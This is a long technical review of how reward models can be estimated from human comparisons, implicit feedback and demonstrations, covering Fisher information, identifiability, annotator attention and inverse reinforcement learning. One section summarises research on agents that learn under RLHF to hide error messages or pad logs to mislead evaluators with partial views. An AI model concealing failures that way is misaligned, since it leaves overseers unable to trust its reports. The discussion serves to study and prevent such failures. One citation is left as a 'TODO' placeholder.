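Some true labels are essential, since without them the estimator does not converge to the right value. If the guesses are 2 and 4, a judgment that 2 is closer shows only that the true label is below 3, so it could be 2 or −50. Comparisons can make the estimate more precise, but whether they are worth buying depends on their price.

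In a test on the politeness of online requests, the method gave a more precise estimate of how hedging relates to politeness than simpler ways of spending the same budget. The comparisons in that test were calculated from human politeness scores, so they didn't include the errors that real annotators would add when making comparisons.

### Copies, clicks and silence

With implicit feedback, such as whether a user copies an answer, the user decides what goes into the record. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, model copying as requiring the user both to be satisfied and to act on that satisfaction. So a user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it, as often happens in casual conversation.

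Let q be the probability that the user is satisfied and t the probability of acting. If the two are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability of a copy is tq. With t known and the log-odds of satisfaction as the target, the information per response is

t·q(1 − q)² / (1 − tq).

When the probability q that a user likes an answer is 0.5, an explicit yes-or-no rating provides 0.25 units of Fisher information about the log-odds of q. If users act on 80% of the answers they like, a logged response provides 0.167 units, so three logged responses are as informative as two ratings. If they act on only 25%, a logged response provides 0.036 units, and it takes seven to match one rating.

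If t is unknown, separating it from q becomes a bigger problem than precision. A copy rate of 20% could come from users who like 25% of the answers and copy 80% of those, or from users who like 80% and copy 25% of those. Wang and colleagues fit two networks, one for satisfaction and one for acting, and proved that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probability of each explanation for silence is correct. That condition is hard to meet because the likelihood of the copies depends only on the product tq. The data therefore can't determine the two networks' estimates separately unless something else restricts them, such as a feature that affects acting but not satisfaction.

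The method learned accurate reward models in tests on three preference data sets. However, the implicit feedback was simulated from explicit ratings, with the simulated user's probability of acting dependent on the true preference. The tests therefore do not show how well the method separates satisfaction from habit among real users.

### What disagreement can mean

Forced choices hide ties, because an annotator who finds two responses equally good must still pick one, and the label looks like any other. The Bradley–Terry likelihood has no category for ties. As *TODO* (2024) points out, neither does the loss used in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

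Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what such labels can reveal. In their model each annotator has a stable type, and on a given question answers +1 for A, −1 for B or 0 for neither. The zero covers ties, refusals and abstentions. A forced-choice interface turns each zero into A or B by a fair coin toss. Let m be the average answer of one type of annotator. Three numbers describe the question:

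- μ, the average of m over the population, which is the average preference;
- τ, the variance of m between people, which measures lasting disagreement;
- α, the share of answers that are really zero.

The recorded share of A is (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous labels determine μ. They determine nothing else. Saravanan and colleagues proved that every combination with

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

produces exactly the same labels. If 70% of labels favor A, for example, then μ = 0.4, the share of hidden ties could be anything up to 0.6, and lasting disagreement could be anything up to 0.84.

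No test based on anonymous forced choices can distinguish between three possible explanations for an even split between A and B. Everyone might have a slight preference that changes from moment to moment (τ = 0, α = 0), half the population might always choose A and the other half always B (τ = 1, α = 0), or everyone might be indifferent (τ = 0, α = 1). A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, offer different answers to different people in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

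The average preference also averages people's choices rather than their rewards. Suppose 30% of people prefer A by a reward difference of 5 and 70% prefer B by 1. The average reward favors A by 0.8, yet annotators choose B 51% of the time. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that anonymous labels cannot in general reveal the average reward when people's preferences differ. Linking each label to just one other from the same person makes an approximate correction possible.

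### Repeated questions and the option to abstain

Asking each person the same question twice reveals lasting disagreement between people. In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, an annotator's two answers are independent once the annotator's type is fixed, so their covariance, τ, comes only from stable differences between annotators. τ also equals twice the difference between how often two different annotators disagree and how often one annotator, asked twice, gives different answers. If those rates are 50% and 20%, then τ = 2 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.6.

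An option to abstain reveals α, because annotators no longer have to turn a zero into a choice. It does not reveal τ, and repeats do not reveal α, so only the two together determine all three numbers. In simulations with 512 anonymous labels per question, choosing among the three responses to disagreement was close to guesswork. It became reliable once the data included enough repeats and answers with an abstention option.

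The theorem gives sample sizes that are sufficient but far larger than necessary. Suppose τ and α each lie at least 0.1 from the thresholds at which the developer would act differently. The theorem then guarantees a 95% probability of classifying one question correctly with about 15,000 repeated pairs, along with other labels. But if μ = 0 and τ = 0.6, about 250 pairs are enough to estimate τ to within 0.1 with the same confidence, provided that the anonymous labels determine μ precisely.

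Both remedies depend on how people behave. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes passing impressions look like lasting disagreement. Some may also use an abstention button to save effort. And a large τ could mean that people hold different values or merely that they read the instructions differently.

It is optimistic to assume that people break ties as a fair coin would. Suppose 40% of answers are ties, the rest split evenly, and people resolve three-quarters of their ties in favor of the response shown first. That response then gets 60% of the labels, and the estimated reward difference is 0.41 instead of zero. There is some evidence that unstable answers do lean one way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF data sets was systematic and directional.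 Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Under the fair-coin model, removing unstable answers would make a majority clearer but would not systematically reverse it.

The standard error can also come out too small if the record omits who gave each label. Suppose 100 people each answer an evenly split question four times, giving 400 labels, and τ = 0.6. Any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.6, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. The standard error of the estimated log-odds is then 0.17, while the formula for independent labels gives 0.10. An analyst who knows which labels came from the same person can correct for this.

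### Hidden types of annotator

We can know that people differ without knowing what each group wants. Suppose the reward is linear in known features, each annotator has a personal weight vector β, and we want to learn the distribution of β in the population. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, showed that one two-way comparison per person cannot identify this distribution, even with infinitely many people.

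The proof uses a population in which half the people have weights β and the other half have −β. If the first group chooses A with probability p, the second chooses it with probability 1 − p, so A's overall share is 50%. This holds for every pair of responses and every β, including β = 0, when nobody cares about any of the features.

A choice among three options can distinguish these cases. Let A, B and C have values of 2, 0 and −2 on a single feature, and let the two types have weights of 1 and −1. Every two-way comparison splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about the feature. But when people pick the best of all three, both types tend to avoid the middle option, so A is chosen 44% of the time, B 12% and C 44%. If nobody cared, each would be chosen a third of the time.

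Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. One choice per person, from at least three options, identifies the whole distribution of β under these conditions:

- Choices follow the multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards linear in the features.
- The moments of the distribution of β are finite and do not grow too quickly, which holds for a normal distribution.
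- The features of every option vary over a continuous region that includes zero.
- The options a person sees are unrelated to that person's type.

The condition on the features is hard to meet exactly with text, since a data set contains a finite number of responses. The last condition fails if people write their own prompts, because what they ask about is likely related to what they value.

Two-way comparisons can work if each person answers enough of them. The feature differences must span every direction in which β can vary, so a model with 4,096 features needs at least 4,096 different comparisons per person. Even that number assumes we know the person's choice probabilities exactly, and a single answer to each comparison is not enough to determine them.

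To test the theory, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and gave each user one choice. They used an EM algorithm to sort the users into types and train a language model for each type. With three-way choices, the best model predicted 58% of preferences for each of the opposite personalities, compared with 52% and 55% with two-way choices. Models trained with the true types reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, two-way choices did slightly better, at 65% against 63%. The gain for the opposite personalities is in the predicted direction but small, and part of it may come from the extra information in any three-way choice.

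Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that features determine the rewards. In their model, the items' rewards follow a joint normal distribution across the population. The correlations show whether people who like one item also tend to like another. If all items have the same average reward, every two-way comparison splits evenly, whatever the correlations are. If the analyst fixes the level and scale of the rewards, and the rewards vary in every remaining direction, best-of-three choices identify both the averages and the correlations.

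They also proved that the number of three-way answers needed for an error of ε grows as n²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The number they proved sufficient also includes a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is a lower bound on the probability of every possible ordering of three items. Even if all six orderings are equally likely, that factor is about 5 × 10¹⁸. The theorem shows which kind of data can reveal the correlations, but it gives no practical guide to how many answers to collect.

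## Allowing for unknown attention, consistency and beliefs

The calculations so far mostly treat annotators' traits, such as how closely they read and what they think they are looking at, as known. A developer usually has to learn these traits from the same labels as the reward. Each trait is then a nuisance parameter, an unknown that the developer must estimate or assume in order to infer the reward. Depending on which comparisons the developer collects, a nuisance parameter may leave the precision of the reward estimate unchanged or may make the reward unidentifiable.

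### Effective information

Let θ be the target and η the nuisance parameter, with scores s_θ and s_η. The total information matrix has entries I_θθ = E(s_θ²), I_ηη = E(s_η²) and I_θη = I_ηθ = E(s_θ·s_η). Suppose an estimator T is unbiased for θ whatever the value of η.

1. The average of T rises one for one with θ and does not change with η. Differentiating as in the original proof shows that T has covariance 1 with s_θ and covariance 0 with s_η.
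2. The best linear prediction of s_θ from s_η is I_θη·I_ηη⁻¹·s_η. Subtracting it leaves a remainder u = s_θ − I_θη·I_ηη⁻¹·s_η.
3. The covariance of T and u is therefore also 1.
4. The variance of u is I_θθ − I_θη·I_ηη⁻¹·I_ηθ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Var(T) ≥ 1 / (I_θθ − I_θη·I_ηη⁻¹·I_ηθ).

The denominator is the effective information about θ. With several nuisance parameters, I_ηη is a matrix and the formula stays the same. The bound equals θ's diagonal entry in the inverse of the full information matrix, so software that inverts the full matrix already accounts for η being unknown. An analyst who uses 1/I_θθ instead gets the limit that applies when η is known.

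The subtracted term is never negative, so an additional unknown can't increase the information. The term is zero if the two scores are uncorrelated. If it equals I_θθ, the effective information is zero, and s_θ is a multiple of s_η (or a linear combination of the nuisance scores, if there are several). A small change in θ then has the same effect on the likelihood as some change in η, and no unbiased estimator of θ has finite variance. By Rothenberg's theorem, θ is also unidentifiable if the rank of the full information matrix stays constant nearby.

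For example, suppose annotators favor whichever response they see first, by an unknown amount b in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when B comes first. With 400 labels and choice probabilities near one half, I_dd and I_bb are both about 100, and I_db is a quarter of the difference between the number of labels with A first and the number with B first.

| Labels with A first | Labels with B first | Effective information about d | Lowest standard error |
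|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 100 | 75 | 0.12 |
| 380 | 20 | 19 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | No finite bound |

If the developer shows A and B in each order equally often, not knowing the bias does not make the estimate of the reward difference any less precise, but if A always comes first, the developer cannot separate the bias from the reward difference, however many labels they collect.

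### When attention is unknown

Attention is harder to deal with than presentation order because it multiplies the reward difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing A as

b + β·d.

Here d is the reward difference the annotator would see after weighing all the relevant information, β ≥ 0 measures attention, and b is a default unrelated to the reward, such as a habit of choosing the first or the longer response. Setting b = 0 and β = 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

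The form comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. If each unit of information takes effort κ, the best strategy produces log-odds equal to a default plus the difference in value divided by κ, so β = 1/κ. Xing uses this result as motivation and does not derive the whole model from it. In practice, β also reflects skill and consistency, since an annotator who reads carefully but answers erratically produces the same labels as one who hardly reads.

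If b and β are known, one label carries information β²·q(1 − q) about d, where q is the probability of choosing A. Halving β cuts the information to about a quarter when the choices are close to even.

Xing also derived a lower bound on the number of labels needed to decide which response is better. Suppose b = 0, β is known, and d is either δ or −δ. Any method whose error probability is at most α in both cases needs at least

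n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ·tanh(βδ/2))

labels. For small βδ, this is about 4(1 − 2α)²/(βδ)². The table uses δ = 0.5 and α = 5%.

| Attention β | Information per label about d | Lowest standard error, 400 labels | Xing's lower bound on labels for the sign | Labels that a majority vote needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.10 | 13 | about 43 |
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.20 | 52 | about 170 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 324 | about 1,080 |

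A majority vote is the best possible test in this setting, so the true requirement is more than three times Xing's bound. The bound still scales correctly with attention, since a fivefold drop in β raises both the bound and the true requirement about 25-fold. At β = 0 every label is a coin toss, so no method does better than guessing.

If β is unknown, the labels on one pair can't determine the size of d. The information matrix for d and β has diagonal entries q(1 − q)β² and q(1 − q)d², and q(1 − q)βd off the diagonal. Its rank is one, and for any d other than zero the effective information about d is

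q(1 − q)β² − (q(1 − q)βd)² / (q(1 − q)d²) = 0.

Only the product of β and the reward difference d can be identified from the labels. A reward difference of 0.5 with β = 1 and one of 2.5 with β = 0.2 both make annotators choose A 62% of the time. The better response can still be identified if β is positive and there is no default, but not if there is an unknown default.

If β is the same for every comparison, only the common unit of reward is missing, as in the earlier case of an unknown noise level. Far more is lost if attention varies from pair to pair. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit if β = 1 for every pair. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit equally well if β is 1/9 for A–B, 1 for B–C and 1/5 for A–C. Xing proved that without defaults, any set of rewards that agrees with every observed majority fits for some choice of β for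 each pair. If each pair can also have its own default, any rewards fit, including ones that reverse the order. A developer who ignores the variation and fits the Bradley–Terry model may get the ranking wrong.

### Two explanations for an even split

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 50–50 split means the two responses are equally good. In Xing's model, it may also mean that one is much better but annotators didn't notice why. For example, an answer might contain a subtle factual error that takes ten minutes to check, while the annotators spend one minute on it. From the labels alone, this case looks the same as a real tie.

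A label can be as unpredictable as possible and still carry almost no information about the reward. Suppose d is equally likely to be 2 or −2, and there is no default. Both choices are then equally likely, so the label has one bit of entropy whatever β is. It carries 0.47 bits about which response is better when β = 1, but only 0.007 bits when β = 0.1.

The earlier advice that comparisons with a choice probability near one half are the most informative assumes that attention is the same for every comparison. If a developer picks pairs only because past labels split evenly, some will be pairs that annotators can't evaluate, and asking about those again yields very little information.

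Attention, or something like it, varies a great deal between people. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known and β could be estimated for each person. Estimates of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so for near-even choices, an answer from the most sensitive participant carried about 36 times as much information as one from the least sensitive. At the same true difference, participants were also more likely to choose a bar when they looked at it longer. A default would predict this, but people may also look longer at an option because they already favor it. The task tested perception, so the variation may differ in size when people judge chatbot answers.

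### Annotators who see only part of what happened

People can pay full attention and still misjudge an AI system because they don't see everything it did. A user may see an assistant's final message but not the web pages it read or the commands it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out how much such a person's choices reveal.

If annotators see complete trajectories and follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible trajectory up to one shared constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

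An annotator who sees only part of what happened has to guess the rest. Lang and colleagues assume that the annotator assigns a probability to each trajectory that might have produced the observation o, then compares expected returns under these beliefs. A developer who ignores these beliefs will learn how good each trajectory looks to the annotator, and will train the system to produce trajectories that look good.

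In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installing software can hide error messages. An empty log then means either that the agent skipped the installation or that the installation failed and the agent hid the error. If annotators tend to assume the harmless explanation, they prefer an empty log to one with an error, so ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, a failure they call deceptive inflation. In another example, a successful installation adds nothing to the log. Suspicious annotators assume that the agent skipped the step, so it learns to produce long logs that they would rather not read, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. They proved that if each trajectory always produces the same observation, then whenever ordinary RLHF finds a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy shows at least one of these failures relative to any optimal policy that RLHF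 would reject.

Suppose instead that the developer knows the annotators' beliefs. Let B be the matrix with one row for each observation, listing the probability that the annotator assigns to each trajectory, and let G be the list of true returns. The choices then determine the expected returns BG up to a constant. The earlier formula for Fisher information still applies if we replace the feature difference x with the difference between two rows of B, and the weights with G.

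Even unlimited comparisons cannot rule out a change in G that some reward function could produce and that B averages to zero for every observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. In the first installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If annotators consider the two cases equally likely, returns of 5 and 5 lead to the same choices as returns of 15 and −5. An agent trained on the second pair would suppress errors even though the developer's model of human beliefs is correct.

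The ambiguity disappears in the second installation example because a given state's reward contributes to several trajectories, and the annotators' choices about the other trajectories supply the missing information.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four versions of these examples, using simulated annotators and giving the algorithm their exact beliefs and choice probabilities. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. The version that accounted for beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. It also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

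No developer will know people's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The guarantee weakens as the problem approaches ambiguity, because when the choices barely distinguish two sets of returns, a slight mistake about annotators' beliefs can change which set fits better.

### Modeling which features people notice

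No one could write down a probability for every possible trajectory, and people probably do not have all these probabilities in their heads. A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), describes beliefs in terms of features. Each trajectory has true features, the evaluator believes it has certain features, and the evaluator's rating is a weighted sum of the believed features. The aim is to recover the weights and apply them to the true features.

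With no prior restriction on the weights, ratings determine the value of every trajectory if and only if each trajectory's true features are a linear combination of the features the evaluator believes the shown items have. This condition does not require the evaluator to be right about any particular item.

In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it, so the believed value of that feature is zero in all four. The ratings therefore carry no information about how much the evaluator minds vulnerabilities, and a reward fitted to the ratings could even favor vulnerabilities.

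Suppose a fifth piece of code has a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice. If validity is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5, the evaluator rates the new code −3 and the misjudged code 2, although their true features are identical. If the developer knows which vulnerability the evaluator missed, they can recover the weight of −5 from the ratings and correctly value the misjudged code at −3. If the developer assumes that the evaluator noticed both vulnerabilities, a least-squares fit to the ratings gives a weight of −2.5, half the true value.

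Lang and Forré's main results assume exact numerical ratings, so they concern what can be identified, not how precisely it can be estimated. With noisy labels, all the information about a feature's weight comes from items on which people's beliefs about that feature vary. If annotators notice the vulnerability in only 5% of the relevant comparisons and the developer knows which ones, 10,000 labels give only as much information about that weight as 500 would if annotators always noticed it.

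They also relax the requirement to know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. A richer model "covers" the true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the true model allows. If the richer model has no ambiguity, any weights that fit the ratings in that model give the correct values. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, hoping that human concepts and beliefs are both linear combinations of those features.

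This proposal replaces one hard requirement with two easier ones, but meeting one makes the other harder to meet. A larger set of features is more likely to cover the human's concepts, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model and adds weights to estimate.

### Goals and irrationality

Limited attention and mistaken beliefs are two reasons people's choices can depart from their goals. If the analyst allows for every possible departure, they can learn nothing about the goals from behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

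For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The planner is a nuisance parameter flexible enough to reproduce any effect of the reward, so the effective information about the reward is zero. Xing's result that any rewards fit when every pair has its own default is a small example of the same problem.

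The ambiguity can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy an AI system follows, some reward function compatible with the person's behavior makes the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of possible explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function, and showed that this does not solve the problem:

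1. A program for any pair that fits can be turned into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward.
2. A program for the policy can be turned into an absurd pair with a few more instructions. One such pair is a person who wants nothing and follows the policy anyway. Another is a person whose only reward comes from taking exactly the actions in the policy.
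3. The absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

The same holds for reversed goals. If we replace R with −R and the planner with one that flips the sign of its input before planning, the behavior is identical and the program is only slightly longer or shorter. A person who tries to get what they want is then described as someone who wants the opposite and always does the worst possible thing to get it.

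Even a small difference in program length can create a meaningful preference between the two pairs. If a prior halves the probability for every extra bit of program and the reversed pair takes 10 more bits, the prior favors the original pair by about 1,000 to 1. But these odds depend on the programming language, and data can't change them because both pairs predict the same behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture that the description people would find reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their support for this is weaker. They point out that human biases involve a lot of detail, and that philosophers and economists have never found a simple way to separate biases from goals. However, human behavior is also very complex, and the reasonable description might still be the shortest program that generates it. The argument about reversed goals does not depend on this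 conjecture.

The problem also arises with plausible planners, as a poker example shows. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see Alice's reasoning might tell them apart by checking whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would need to know which parts of her thinking represented which. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly on what she knows.

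### Assumptions that separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply, about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. The simplest is that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. In Xing's model, this assumption is the condition β ≥ 0. Labels from someone with reward difference d and attention β are identical to those from someone with −d and −β, so ruling out negative β removes the reversed goal.

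Stronger assumptions make more of the objective identifiable, but they can be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes a bias towards short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An AI system that acted on this inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

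Shah and colleagues tested whether a program can learn the biases instead. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone is not enough, because a person could consistently pursue the opposite of their goals. They therefore also either assumed that people are close to optimal or included tasks with known goals. In the second case, the program first learns how the person plans from the tasks with known goals, then uses this to infer the goals in the remaining tasks.

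The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid, some of them shortsighted, overconfident or too cautious. Learning the planner gave better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planner was a neural network that only approximated planning, and this approximation lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better overall. This is evidence about the planning networks of 2019 more than about learning biases in general, but it does show that a flexible model of human error can reduce overall accuracy.

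Effective information shows how much known goals can contribute. Suppose β is 0.5, the target pair has a reward difference of 1, and there are 400 labels on it. If β were known, the lowest standard error would be 0.21. If β is unknown and there are no other data, there is no finite bound. Another 400 labels on a pair whose difference is known to be 1 bring the limit down to 0.29. Unlimited labels on the target pair would lower it only to 0.21, because the remaining error comes from the estimate of β. This requires people to be equally attentive to both pairs, which is doubtful if the known pair is easy and the target pair is hard. The "known" goal is also an assumption, since a participant told to pick the better answer may mainly want to finish quickly.

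A known bias can reveal goals that rational behavior would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behavior carries no information about the rewards. An optimist underestimates the danger and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer which reward is larger.

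People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behavior. A developer could try to build these assumptions into the system. But Armstrong and Mindermann also document limits to this agreement. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, people disagree about which choice is rational in some well-known gambles, and the order of survey questions can change what people say they value. Where people's judgments differ, the developer has to choose whose to use.

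Assuming that everyone shares the same traits is riskier still. Suppose a developer measures a β of 2.70 for the most sensitive participant in the rotated-bar experiment and applies it to the least sensitive, whose β is 0.45. The developer would then estimate a true reward difference of 1 as 0.17. A more cautious developer could assume only that each person's β lies somewhere in that range and that there are no defaults. Log-odds of 1 would then mean a reward difference between 0.37 and 2.2, however many labels that person supplied.

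## Estimating rewards and values from observed behaviour over time

People also reveal their preferences through sequences of actions, such as a driver's turns or a patient's decisions about when to see a doctor. Each action reflects both its immediate reward and the future reward the person expects it to lead to. A driver who takes a slow side street to reach a fast road does not necessarily like side streets, so the analyst has to separate the two.

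Computer scientists call the inference of rewards from such behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, and economists call it dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived at closely related formulas. Their aims differ, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes this as a difference between a culture of inference in economics and a culture of control in reinforcement learning. Economists might want to predict the effect of cutting Denmark's high tax on new cars, which past data cannot show because the tax has hardly varied. Computer scientists usually want to train an agent. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

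### A model of people who look ahead

A person's behaviour policy b(a|s) gives the probability that they take action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, and the value of a policy is its expected return. The discount factor γ sets how much weight the person gives to future rewards, from none when γ is 0 to almost full weight when γ is close to 1.

John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine set the pattern for dynamic discrete choice. At every step, each action's reward includes a random shock that the person sees and the analyst does not. The person picks the action with the highest total of immediate reward, shock and discounted future value. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities are

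b(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′, and

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E(V(s′)) and V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)).

Here s′ is the next state, and V(s) is the expected total from state s onwards, including shocks. The formula for b is the softmax rule, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there are two actions and γ = 0. For larger γ, the log-odds equal the difference in Q, which combines immediate and future rewards. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the same rule follows from the assumption that people get a bonus for varying their actions.

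### What demonstrations leave open

Suppose a person is in one of two states and can stay or switch at each step. The discount factor is 0.9. Staying in state 2 earns 1, and every other move earns 0. Solving the equations gives V = 10.94 in state 1 and 11.70 in state 2. In state 1, the person switches 67% of the time, and in state 2, they stay 84% of the time.

Potential shaping with a potential Φ of 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2 adds 0.9·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′.

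| Move | Original reward | Change | Altered reward | Probability of the move | Log of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | −1.09 |
| 1→2 | 0 | +9 | 9 | 67% | −0.41 |
| 2→2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 84% | −0.17 |
| 2→1 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 16% | −1.86 |

The altered reward function predicts exactly the same behaviour as the original, even though it describes someone who loves arriving in state 2, hates leaving it and gets nothing from being there. Choices depend only on differences in Q within a state, and these don't change because both Q values in state 2 fall by 10 and those in state 1 stay the same.

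Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this is the full extent of the ambiguity when people follow the softmax rule and rewards depend only on the state and action. For any behaviour policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any choice of V, exactly one reward function fits:

r(s, a) = log b(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E(V(s′)).

Demonstrations therefore leave one number per state undetermined. In the example, the reward function has four numbers and the behaviour policy supplies two. Comparisons between all possible trajectory fragments would determine all four.

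Demonstrators who never make mistakes reveal even less. Suppose the person always heads for state 2 and stays there, and that rewards depend only on the current state. This behaviour shows that the reward in state 2 is at least as high as in state 1, but not how much higher. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) described the set of state-based rewards that make a given policy optimal in any finite problem. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but the data support it no better than the other reward functions in the set.

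### Additional information that identifies the reward

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) showed that choice data cannot identify rewards of unrestricted form unless the analyst fixes the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor, and the current and future rewards of one reference action.

Such a normalization can be wrong even when it seems harmless. If the analyst assumes that staying put earns no reward in either state, the result is the altered reward function in the table, which gives the correct best policy in the original environment. But suppose a new environment returns the person to state 1 after every step in state 2, whichever action they take there. Starting from state 1, the policy of moving to state 2 whenever possible and choosing "stay" there is then worth 4.7 under the original rewards and 47 under the altered ones. An agent that trusted the altered rewards might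 therefore give up as much as ten times what access to state 2 is worth.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to transfer a normalized reward function to a new environment. The obvious method estimates the reward and then treats it as known, which carries errors from the old environment into the new one. Solving the equations for both environments together removes the largest part of this effect. Neither method can correct a false normalization, because both converge to the same answer with unlimited data.

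Observing behaviour under a second discount factor or in a second environment can replace the normalization. With a discount factor of 0.5, the person in the example would switch from state 1 to state 2 59% of the time under the original rewards and 99% of the time under the altered ones. Cao and colleagues proved that two sets of demonstrations with the same reward function identify it up to a constant if the discount factors or transition probabilities differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same altered reward function. The remaining constant does not affect choices in a task that never ends.

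The two settings must also differ enough for the data to be useful. With a second discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5, the original rewards predict a switch 66% of the time and the altered rewards 69%. That gap would reach two standard errors after about 1,300 choices in state 1. More generally, Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward when the equations are nearly redundant.

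A known deadline can also help. If no rewards follow the last step, choices on that step depend only on immediate rewards. In the two-state example, choices one step earlier also depend on how much more the last step is worth in one state than in the other. Together, the choices on these two steps give three independent constraints on the four rewards, enough to determine them up to a constant. This works only if the reward function stays the same as the deadline approaches.

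### Bounding the error of a single number

The person in the example has four unknown rewards, so an ordinary information matrix is enough. In a medical problem, the state might include a patient's age, symptoms and history, and the reward could be any function of these. An unrestricted function has infinitely many parameters, so there is no finite information matrix to invert. But the analyst may need to estimate only one number, such as the value of a policy.

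Semiparametric efficiency theory bounds the error of such a number by breaking the problem into many one-parameter problems:

1. Choose a smooth family of data distributions that belongs to the model, has a single parameter t, and contains the true distribution at t = 0. Let s be its score at t = 0, and let ψ(t) be the target.
2. Within this family, the Cramér–Rao bound for estimating the target from n independent observations is ψ′(0)² / (n·E(s²)).
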